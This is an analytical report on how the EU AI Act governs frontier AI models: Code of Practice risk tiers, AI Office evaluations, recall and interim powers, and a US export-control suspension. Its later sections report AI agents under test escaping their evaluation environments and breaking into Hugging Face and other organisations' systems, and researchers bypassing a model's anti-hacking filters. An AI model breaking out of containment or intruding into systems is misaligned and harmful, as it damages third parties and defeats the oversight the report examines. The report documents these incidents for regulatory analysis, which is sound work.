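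It is less clear how far the Act covers a model that stays inside the company, as GPT-6.1 Astra did. The Act's exclusion for research and prototyping ends when a model reaches the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but not if the model poses systemic risk. If a company's programmers work with an unreleased frontier model every day, an authority could consider this use even if the company calls it testing.

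### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 gives the provider of a model with systemic risk four further duties. activeMind.legal's *Article 55* reproduces the legal text, which in outline requires the provider to:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including tests in which people deliberately try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks that could arise in the EU from the model's development, release or use
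- document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible corrective measures
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack

The article sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be and does not specify which tests the provider must run. Most of the detail is in the voluntary Code of Practice. A provider that does not follow the Code must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means, unless it can rely on a harmonised standard.

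### How a company decides under the Code

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the duties of Article 55 into a procedure. The company first writes a safety framework describing how it will assess risks and how much risk it will accept. It must have the framework ready at least two weeks before release. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests frontier models, published a template that companies can fill in, based mainly on the Code.

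For each model, the company then identifies the systemic risks. It must always consider weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The behaviour OpenAI reported in GPT-6.1 Astra would mainly concern loss of control. The company must also look for other risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights, and describe how each could lead to harm.

Next, it tests the model and compares the results with risk tiers that it has set in advance. Suppose a company measures cyber offence with 100 hacking tasks and has set these tiers:

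| Tier | Tasks solved | What the company requires before release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 20 | Monitoring for misuse |
| 2 | 20 to 49 | Filters that block hacking requests |
| 3 | 50 or more | No release until stronger safeguards have proved effective |

The model solves 16 tasks when given a simple instruction and one attempt at each, which would put it in tier 1. The testers then give it better tools and several attempts, as a determined hacker would, and it solves 46, which puts it in tier 2. The Code also requires a safety margin, because tests can miss some of what a model can do. If the company has set its margin at five tasks, it must treat the model as if it had solved 51, which is tier 3, and hold it back until the safeguards for that tier work.

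The model is the same in all three cases, but whether the company may release it depends on how hard the testers tried and how large a margin the company chose. The Code requires state-of-the-art testing that reflects what real attackers could do, so a company that stopped after the first attempt would violate the Code. But the Code sets no figures for the tiers or the margin.

artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the commitment that follows. The company must decide whether the risks are acceptable, and on that basis whether to go on with the development, release or use of the model. If they are not, it has to add safeguards, restrict access or keep the model off the market, and then assess the risks again.

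CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that companies define the tiers before testing. Companies can choose how much risk to accept but, like the developer of the hiring tool, they must choose before they see the results. However, a company may revise its framework between models if it explains the changes. In the example, it could raise the tier 3 limit from 50 tasks to 60 before testing the next version. The AI Office would see the change but would not have to approve it first.

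It is unclear whether the "bar" that GPT-6.1 Astra missed was one of the limits OpenAI had set under the Code or a separate standard for its products. If it was a separate standard, the Code might have allowed the release.

### What the AI Office receives

The company must send the AI Office a report on the model by the time it places the model on the market. In the report, the company explains how it tested the model, what safeguards it added and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must also describe the circumstances in which that justification would no longer hold.

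The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice allows one delay. The full report can arrive up to 15 working days after release if the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith and the company promptly supplies a shorter version with its reasons for going ahead. Millions of people could therefore use a model for three weeks before the AI Office has seen the full results of its safety tests.

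Neither Article 55 nor the Code requires the company to wait for an answer. If the AI Office disagrees with the company's conclusion, it has to use the Commission's powers to restrict or withdraw the model.

Public bodies test some frontier models. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September 2026 and was testing both. But Anthropic had supplied Mythos 5 to selected customers since June, and OpenAI had begun to release GPT-6 Astra a week earlier.

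### Outside evaluators

Under the Code, the company's own tests are normally not enough. It must also have qualified, independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks. There are two exceptions:

- The model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as another model that has already gone through the assessment.
- The company looked for suitable evaluators early enough and could not find any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

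OpenAI would have struggled to use the first exception for GPT-6.1 Astra, at least for the risks on which the model did worse than its predecessor. The second exception is harder to judge from outside, because the company decides who is suitable.

An outside evaluator might notice that the company in the example had tested its model with only one attempt per task. But the evaluator has less power than the notified body that examines the stadium software, because it has no certificate to refuse. The company can disagree with the evaluator's findings and release the model anyway. The report to the AI Office must still include those findings, which could be awkward for the company if it ignored them.

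No public authority designates these evaluators, whereas member states designate notified bodies. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) shows that in June 2026, ten months after the duty to evaluate frontier models began to apply, the AI Office was still asking experts how independent and well qualified evaluators should be. An evaluator that depends on one large developer for most of its income has the same conflict of interest as a notified body, but the Code has no comparably detailed rules to limit it.

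### Who has signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. Only a few of them make models advanced enough for the safety chapter to matter. Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the safety chapter and must show by other means that it meets the copyright and transparency rules.

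Soares (2026) notes in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Meta has not signed the Code of Practice. The Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed it either, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Article 55 still binds any of these companies that places a model with systemic risk on the EU market.

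Signing the Code makes it easier for a company to show that it complies with the Act. The European Commission concentrates on whether signatories keep to the Code, while other companies have to work out and defend their own method. A signatory that breaks its commitments loses this advantage. The Commission can fine it for breaching the Act, but there is no separate penalty for breaching the Code.

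### How Claude Fable 5 went offline

In June 2026, the US government intervened against Claude Fable 5, a frontier model that Anthropic had judged safe enough to release. Anthropic had launched it on 9 June with filters meant to stop people from using it for hacking. The company also supplied Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for cyber defence.

Three days later, the US Commerce Department restricted both models under export control law. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to suspend access by all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it complied by switching off both models for everyone.

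Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as a letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required an individual licence before any foreign national could use the models. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known case of the United States using export controls against a particular frontier model.

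The stated ground was national security, but Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the model's filters. They had made Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. These findings would be a strong objection to singling out Fable 5, but they come from the company with the most to lose from the order.

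The official account is less specific. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He acknowledged that the order had not gone through a review by several departments, which he said the law did not require.

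Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

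A US government decision left European customers without Fable 5 for more than two weeks. The government acted faster than the AI Act's procedures would normally allow, but without published criteria or an established process for restoring access.

### Whether an authority should approve frontier models first

A company that wants to sell a new medicine across the EU has to submit its trial results to the European Medicines Agency. The agency assesses the benefits and risks, and the company can sell the medicine only if the Commission then authorises it. Under a similar rule for frontier models, OpenAI would have had to prove to an authority that GPT-6.1 Astra was safe enough, if it had still wanted to release the model.

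Supporters of such a rule can point out that an authority that acts only after release may act too late, because some harm cannot be reversed. If a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone can copy them, and a later ban will not get the copies back. Even a model that stays on the company's own computers could, on the day it is released, help someone plan an attack.

Approval would also take the final decision away from a company that has already spent heavily on the model. The authority could judge all companies' models by the same standard, so a cautious developer would not lose customers to a competitor with looser limits. It could also run the hacking tasks itself instead of reading the company's account of them.

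In November 2026, the campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain raised this last point in an open letter to EU leaders, whose supporters included the computer scientist Stuart Russell. As Uuk (2026) summarises their argument in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU should be able to verify claims such as how much computation they used and how their models performed in tests. The letter calls for full enforcement of the existing rules, up to removing a model from the market. This is different from requiring approval for every release, but an authority would need the same ability to verify claims to run an approval system.

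Even Anthropic wrote, in its statement on the Fable 5 order, that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair process set out in law. A power to block is narrower than requiring approval before release, because a model could go on sale unless the authority objected.

The comparison with medicines has limits. A trial measures how a medicine affects patients with a particular disease, and doctors broadly agree on what counts as success. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and there is no agreed test for most of its risks or agreed limit on how much risk is acceptable. The authority would have to invent its own limits, as companies do now. It might also approve a model that later turned out to be dangerous, and customers would probably trust the approval more than they should.

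Models also change much faster than medicines. A developer may release several versions a year, and new tools can make an existing version more capable. As with the hiring tool, requiring a new assessment for every change would delay useful corrections, but companies would be tempted to use any exemption for changes it was not meant to cover.

In July 2026, a Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had only 38 people in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. They could not examine every new version of every frontier model in depth, and a company might wait months for someone to become available. Large developers could withstand the wait more easily than small ones.

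The Fable 5 case also shows how an authority might misuse such a power. Four members of the House of Representatives from both parties asked the Commerce Department what evidence and criteria it had used, whether other models had the same capability, and whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request that month and warned that this kind of oversight "should not become the long-term default", as NDTV Profit reports. Both companies have a commercial interest in fewer restrictions, but the legislators' questions would apply to any authority that can stop a product without explaining why.

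Finally, approval before release would not cover what happens earlier. A company that decides not to release a model can keep testing it, and a model that tends to exceed its limits could do damage during those tests.

These objections are good reasons not to copy the system for medicines in full, but weaker reasons to let a company release its most dangerous class of model before the AI Office has read the full test results. The EU could require the report 30 days before release for any model in one of the higher tiers, and let the AI Office repeat the most important tests and extend the period if the results differed. S&P Global describes a similar but voluntary arrangement in the United States, where developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. The 30 days would be of little use without more people to run the tests, but they would still give the AI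 Office a chance to find out that a model reported to solve 16 hacking tasks can actually solve 46.

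## How the Commission could take a frontier model off the market

On 11 September 2026, less than six weeks after the European Commission gained the power to take AI models off the market, a journalist asked it about incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen reports.

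The hacking example from the previous section, in which a model solves 16 of 100 tasks in a simple test but 46 with better tools and several attempts, shows how a recall might work. Suppose the company runs only the simple test, reports the lower figure to the AI Office and releases the model. Three months later, university researchers repeat the tasks with better tools and publish the higher figure. The Commission could then use Articles 90 to 93 and 101 of the Act, which leave most of the steps to its discretion:

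| Step | When it is compulsory | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Alert from the scientific panel (Article 90) | Never | The AI Office must deal with an alert within two weeks |
| Structured dialogue with the company (Articles 91 to 93) | Never | None |
| Request for information (Article 91) | Before an evaluation that checks compliance | The Commission sets one in each request |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | Before a request for measures to reduce a risk | None |
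| Request to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93) | Never | None |
| Preliminary findings and a hearing (Article 101) | Before a fine | The company has at least 21 days to reply |

### An alert from the scientific panel

The scientific panel is a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), it has at most 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. They may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. According to Uuk, the panel's chair in November 2026 was Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and its vice-chair was Nicolas Moës.

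The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, it can do so when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. In the example, the panel would use the alert to describe the researchers' results and explain why they matter.

A majority of the panel's members must support an alert, so a full panel would need 31 votes. This protects companies from the suspicions of a few experts, but persuading 31 people could take time when most of them have never tested the model. The panel can ask the Commission to obtain information from the company only if a third of the panel's members agree and the AI Office considers the request necessary and proportionate. The AI Office pays members for tasks it requests, but the regulation provides no pay for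 alerts they prepare on their own initiative.

The AI Office then has two weeks to use its powers or close the alert. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the AI Office can ask for more information first. It must explain any refusal to obtain information for the panel, but the regulation does not require it to explain why it closes an alert. Before it acts, it must inform the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states.

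The Commission can also start without an alert, for instance after reading the researchers' paper.

### Questions for the company

The Commission would probably begin by writing to the company to request information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters that such requests always come first and that investigations can follow, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

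Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can request the documents that a provider has to keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, which in practice means organised talks, though the Act does not define the term.

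The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, notes that they were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than the title suggested. Cornelißen reports that more than 30 providers received one. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, quotes a speech in which Virkkunen said the questions covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

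In the example, the Commission would ask how many attempts the company allowed per task and which tools the model had. The Commission might learn from the answers that the test was too weak, but not what a better test would have found, because the company never ran one.

### Testing the model

The AI Office can therefore evaluate the model itself, after consulting the AI Board. *Article 92* of the Act allows it to do so to check the provider's compliance, if the information the provider supplied is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert. An evaluation of systemic risks does not require an earlier request for information, so the AI Office could begin testing as soon as it had read the researchers' paper and consulted the Board.

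Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces, which customers also use, and access to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) goes into much more detail. It has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Conduct of Evaluations and Proceedings* (2026). The Commission can ask for:

- the model's weights, which make up most of its parameters
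- the computers on which the company runs it
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system during a conversation
- everything that the company's own employees can use

What evaluators can learn depends on their access to the model. With a customer's access, they could repeat the 100 hacking tasks, but if the company's filters blocked the tasks, they would not know what the model could do once someone had bypassed the filters. If the company's employees can use a version without filters, the evaluators can ask for it too. With the weights, they could also retrain the model to stop refusing hacking requests, as someone who stole the weights might.

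The company may not restrict this access in ways that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can set a minimum speed, so the company could not, for example, limit the evaluators to one task a day.

The Commission may also require the company to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the company could see the test questions and train its next version to answer them, or adjust its filters during the evaluation. But logs also help a company detect theft, and a stolen copy of a model that can solve 46 hacking tasks would be dangerous. Without logs, the company has to rely more on the evaluators' own security. The regulation allows the Commission to restrict logging only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require, and outside experts must have suitable security procedures.

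The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can find them through a public call, choose them from a standing list, hire them under the EU's procurement rules or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. When judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, as well as contracts with the company or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically exclude an expert. This flexibility may be necessary because many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned by working for the companies that build them.

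The company can object to an expert but cannot choose one, whereas under the Code of Practice it selects its own outside evaluators.

### What Article 93 allows

Suppose the Commission's experts also find that the model solves 46 tasks. With the company's own safety margin of five, the result is 51, so under its own rules the company should not have released the model. The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate":

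| Point | What the Commission can request | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | None |
| (b) | Measures to reduce a risk | An evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level |
| (c) | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | None |

Read literally, the Act requires more evidence for the Commission to request a better filter than to request that the whole model be taken off the market. This may be because point (c) also covers cases unrelated to dangerous capabilities. For example, Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU. If a provider refuses, the Commission may need to restrict its model, and testing the model's hacking abilities would be pointless.

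The literal reading is much harder to defend when danger is the reason for the recall. EU law requires authorities to act proportionately, so the Commission would have to show that no milder measure would be enough. If a filter could stop most of the hacking, a court would ask why the Commission had demanded a recall. The law doesn't require an evaluation before a recall, but the Commission would struggle to answer without one. It would struggle even more to justify a recall based on a claim that AI could end humanity, because no comparable test exists for that.

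Point (a) covers the duties in Article 53, which apply to all providers of general-purpose models, but omits those in Article 55, which are specific to frontier models. The Commission can therefore use it to make a company complete its documentation, but not to make it run the proper tests that Article 55 requires. If those tests are missing, the Commission can fine the company, run its own evaluation and then use point (b), or go straight to point (c). The Act does not explain the omission, which leaves the Commission without the most obvious first remedy of telling the company to test its model properly by a certain date.

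The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, so it is not completely clear what they mean for a model. By analogy, the three measures in point (c) could work as follows in the example:

- Restriction: the company may supply the model only to security firms it has checked.
- Withdrawal: the company may not accept new customers in the EU.
- Recall: the company must also cut off its existing EU customers.

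A recall would affect many people who had never used the model for hacking. A hospital's record system or a bank's customer service that ran on the model would stop working unless it could switch to another one. Article 93 does not require the Commission to allow time for the switch, although proportionality would often be a reason to allow it.

The company can try to avoid all this by proposing measures to reduce the risk during a structured dialogue. The Commission can then make those measures binding and declare that it sees no further grounds for action. For example, the company might promise to block hacking requests from unverified customers and to use stronger tests in future. A settlement could protect people sooner than a long dispute, and the company knows best which safeguards it can build quickly. But the company also knows more about the model than the Commission does, so the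 Commission might accept safeguards that a thorough evaluation would have shown to be inadequate. If the company breaks its promises, the Commission can reopen the case.

### How a request becomes binding

Although Article 93 uses the word "request", the European Commission's *Article 101* allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a requested measure. The same applies to a provider that ignores a request for information, refuses access to its model or breaks the Act's other rules for general-purpose models. A recital in the Act, reproduced in Mishcon's *Recital 169*, confirms that fines are meant to enforce such requests.

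Article 101 caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, 3% would be only €3 million, so the limit would be €15 million. Unlike Article 99, Article 101 has no lower cap for small firms.

The Commission can request a recall without opening formal proceedings, but it must open them to impose a fine. Before fining a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to submit written observations of up to 50 pages, excluding annexes. The draft implementing regulation gave companies only 14 days, according to *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS.

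The company also gets access to the documents the Commission relied on. If the complete versions contain other firms' trade secrets, the company must normally hire outside lawyers, economists or technical experts to read them, and these advisers may not show them to the company. The Commission has five years from the infringement to impose the fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to ten years in total, not counting time in court.

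A fine for disobedience does not take the model off the market. If the company with a turnover of €20 billion earns €2 billion a year from the model in the EU, it could in theory pay €600 million, keep selling the model and still make money. When the AI Office supervises an AI system, it can threaten a penalty for each day the provider ignores an order. For models, Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments in its rules for calculating fines, but it does not clearly create a power to impose them or set a daily rate.

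Most large developers would probably comply anyway, because they have European customers, staff and future products to protect. A company without a presence in the EU, like DeepSeek in the Italian case, would have less to lose.

### Stopping a model in an emergency

An evaluation could take months. If criminals were already using the model to attack hospitals, the Commission would want to act within days. For such cases, Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings. These measures include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market".

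The first condition is that the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The second is a prima facie infringement, meaning that the evidence so far suggests the provider broke the law. In the example, the researchers' results and the company's weak test might be enough.

This is the closest the EU comes to being able to block the release of a frontier model. If the AI Office learned that a company was about to release a model it had barely tested, the Office could try to stop the launch. It would still have to identify an infringement, and the exclusion for research and prototyping makes that difficult before release. Unless the company had, for example, failed to notify the Commission that the model had crossed the computing threshold, or was already using the model in its own products, it could argue that it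 had not yet broken any rule.

The regulation sets no maximum duration for an interim measure. It also does not specify how the company will be heard, but Article 94 of the Act partly addresses this by applying the procedure from the EU's general law on market surveillance. Under that law, a company normally has at least ten working days to comment before an authority acts against its product. In an urgent case, the authority can act first, but it must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and review the measure promptly.

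### Whether the Commission could give itself this power

Parliament and the member states adopted the AI Act, but the Commission adopted the implementing regulation, with the approval of a committee of national representatives. Under the EU treaties, an implementing act can settle how to apply a law but cannot add to it. It is doubtful whether Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation stays within that limit.

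The regulation cites two provisions of the Act as its legal basis, and neither mentions interim measures. Article 92(6) requires the Commission to set out the arrangements for evaluations. Article 101(6) requires it to set out arrangements and "procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may lead to a fine. An order to keep a product off the market is hard to describe as a safeguard for the company that makes it, and Article 5(3) of the regulation applies before the proceedings have begun. The recitals explain the regulation's other main provisions, but not Article 5(3).

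The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, contains a very similar power to order interim measures. Parliament and the member states put that power in the law itself, and they could have done the same in the AI Act.

The Commission could reasonably argue, however, that the implementing regulation only sets out how to use an existing power in urgent cases, and even adds conditions that protect companies. Article 93 of the Act allows it to request that a provider restrict or withdraw a model, and does not require an evaluation first.

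Competition law also provides a precedent. In *Camera Care* (1980), the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission could order interim measures even though the regulation then in force did not mention them. The Court reasoned that the Commission's power to end infringements would be ineffective if the harm was already done by the time of the final decision. It required such measures to be temporary, urgently needed and open to challenge in court.

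That precedent would help the Commission more if it relied directly on Article 93, because the precedent shows that a court may find an implied power in a law, but not that the Commission can extend its own powers through an implementing act. An order under Article 93 would also be easier to enforce, since Article 101 provides for fines when a provider ignores a measure requested under Article 93 but does not mention interim measures. A cautious Commission would therefore base an emergency order on both Article 93 and the provision on interim measures.

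Early commentary, including CMS's note on the draft and PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, mentioned the interim measures without discussing their legal basis. No dispute had tested that basis by early December 2026, when a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg, for *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, that the Commission had only sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic.

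### Who would do the work

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission official who spoke to Soares that month put the AI safety team at 38 people, so the two figures may refer to the same group. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) noted criticism within the EU of the pace of enforcement and the resources for it.

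A small team can evaluate one model well, particularly with outside experts. Evaluating several at once would be harder while also reading safety reports, answering the scientific panel and preparing a case that can withstand a court challenge. If a thorough evaluation occupied six people for three months, 36 people with no other work could complete 24 a year, but in practice they would manage far fewer. The scientific panel adds expertise, but its members have other jobs and are not a permanent testing team.

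The EU can also draw on ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, which was already testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra in September. AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) quotes Regnier as saying the agency received Mythos 5 after "our constructive engagement with Anthropic". It had gained access to OpenAI's latest models earlier. A few days later, he said ENISA had access to most of the most advanced models, according to Ekonomist's *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor*.

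In May, OpenAI offered access to a model for cybersecurity. By then, the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about an earlier Mythos model without obtaining access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* concluded that the EU depended on companies cooperating voluntarily. The Commission has been able to demand access since August, which may have made Anthropic more willing to agree. But the phrase "constructive engagement" suggests another negotiated arrangement, not a formal demand under Article 92.

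Before the Commission can request measures to reduce a risk under point (b) of Article 93, it needs an evaluation "in accordance with Article 92", which the AI Office must carry out or entrust to independent experts. If ENISA found during its own voluntary tests that Mythos 5 was dangerous, a company could argue that those tests were not such an evaluation. The Commission might then have to repeat them under the formal procedure before it could insist on a better filter. Under the literal reading of point (c), however, it could use ENISA's results to request a withdrawal immediately.

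Regnier gave no test results, and AFP's report does not describe the tests. ENISA specialises in cybersecurity, so its work is unlikely to reveal whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The AI Office would need other experts to assess that risk.

### What the courts could do

The company would normally have two months to challenge a recall before the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts. It could then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Although the Act calls the recall a "request", the company could probably still challenge it, because EU courts look at whether a measure has binding legal effects, and a company that ignores the request risks a fine.

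The judges can change the amount of a fine, for example from €600 million to €200 million. When they review the recall, however, they can only decide whether the Commission acted lawfully, and they annul the decision if it did not. They could not replace the recall with an order to install a better filter.

EU judges usually allow an authority some discretion on difficult technical questions, but they check whether its evidence is accurate and complete and whether it supports the conclusion. The Commission could defend a recall more easily if its experts had repeated the university researchers' tests and kept full records than if it had relied on a newspaper article about those tests. If the Commission had used its emergency power, the company could also argue that Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation was invalid.

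The recall would normally stay in force during the court case, which could last for years. To sell the model in the meantime, the company would have to ask the court to suspend the recall. It would need a plausible legal argument and would have to show that waiting for the judgment would cause it serious and irreparable harm. Lost sales alone are usually not enough, because a company can claim compensation later. The judges would also weigh the company's interests against the danger to the public.

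People who want the Commission to recall a model have much weaker rights. A hospital that had suffered an attack could complain to the AI Office and sue the attackers, but it would have little chance of getting a court to order a recall, because under Article 93 the Commission "may" request one but does not have to.

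## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents under test

The procedures for hiring tools, scan readers and frontier models all centre on the decision to sell a system. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models and data. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. In both cases the damage happened before any customer was involved, and it is disputed whether the AI Act applied.

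### What happened in the tests

OpenAI was running an internal cybersecurity evaluation, a test of how well a model can carry out hacking tasks in a closed environment. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) describes how the models escaped from that environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. According to ECO, more than 700 agents running on two OpenAI models joined the attack.

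KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that Irregular, a company that ran tests for Anthropic, had misconfigured them. The models were supposed to attack a simulated network, but they had a real internet connection from the start and entered real systems.

Other developers have had similar incidents. Google announced on 18 September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, also mentioned incidents at Meta and at independent organisations that evaluate models (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*).

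### How the Commission responded

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before telling the public. Commission officials confirmed this on 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, and left open whether they would follow up formally, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Who says so |
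|---|---|---|
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information | The Commission confirms the requests; the date comes from a lawyer whose firm represents providers |
| 9 October | The scientific panel holds a special meeting about the incidents | The Commission |
| 6 November | The AI Office sends OpenAI and Anthropic further questions | Virkkunen, on the record |
| 24 November | The companies' replies arrive | The Commission confirms that it has replies; the date comes from one news site |
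| December or January | The Commission may open formal proceedings | Unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg |

Mätzler, the lawyer, gives the first date as 24 August, while a law firm's note on Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* reports that Virkkunen published a LinkedIn post about the AI rules on the weekend of Saturday 29 August, which may explain the later date.

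The first requests covered more than the break-ins. The note on Mondaq describes one set on safety and security, sent to developers of some of the most advanced models, and another on copyright and training data, sent to more than 30 companies. Boursorama reports that the Commission used that figure for both subjects together. Either way, the figure does not show how many companies had to answer questions about safety. According to Constantin, those questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

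According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, the scientific panel met on 9 October to discuss incidents of loss of control, how well people can monitor models, and "recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps to build more capable AI. Punto Informatico writes that the AI Office sent its requests on the panel's advice, but the first requests went out more than six weeks before this meeting.

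On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. Constantin writes in her summary of that report that the companies had already supplied documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had found them insufficient, but she notes that her own outlet had not verified this. Punto Informatico reports that Virkkunen confirmed the investigation in a speech in Dublin that day, but Constantin, who quotes the speech, says Virkkunen named neither company.

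In Lisbon in November, Virkkunen told ECO and three other news organisations that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions the previous Friday. The office asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. She said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. Bloomberg's sources say the Commission contacted both firms in October, so there may have been two rounds of questions. KultureGeek also reports two requests to each company.

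Bloomberg's report of 4 December goes furthest, citing unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January. The sources also said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. By then, the AI Office had been asking questions for more than three months.

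Some advocates of strict enforcement consider this too slow. Soares reports that Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, called the first requests necessary but not enough to enforce the Act. But the Commission would need to know which model did what, and where, before it could bring a case that would withstand a court challenge.

### Incidents that OpenAI did not report

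The Commission depends heavily on companies to tell it what happened. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* ("OpenAI did not report a security incident") describes how OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May 2026. Independent security researchers, who made the incident public in September, claimed that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim.

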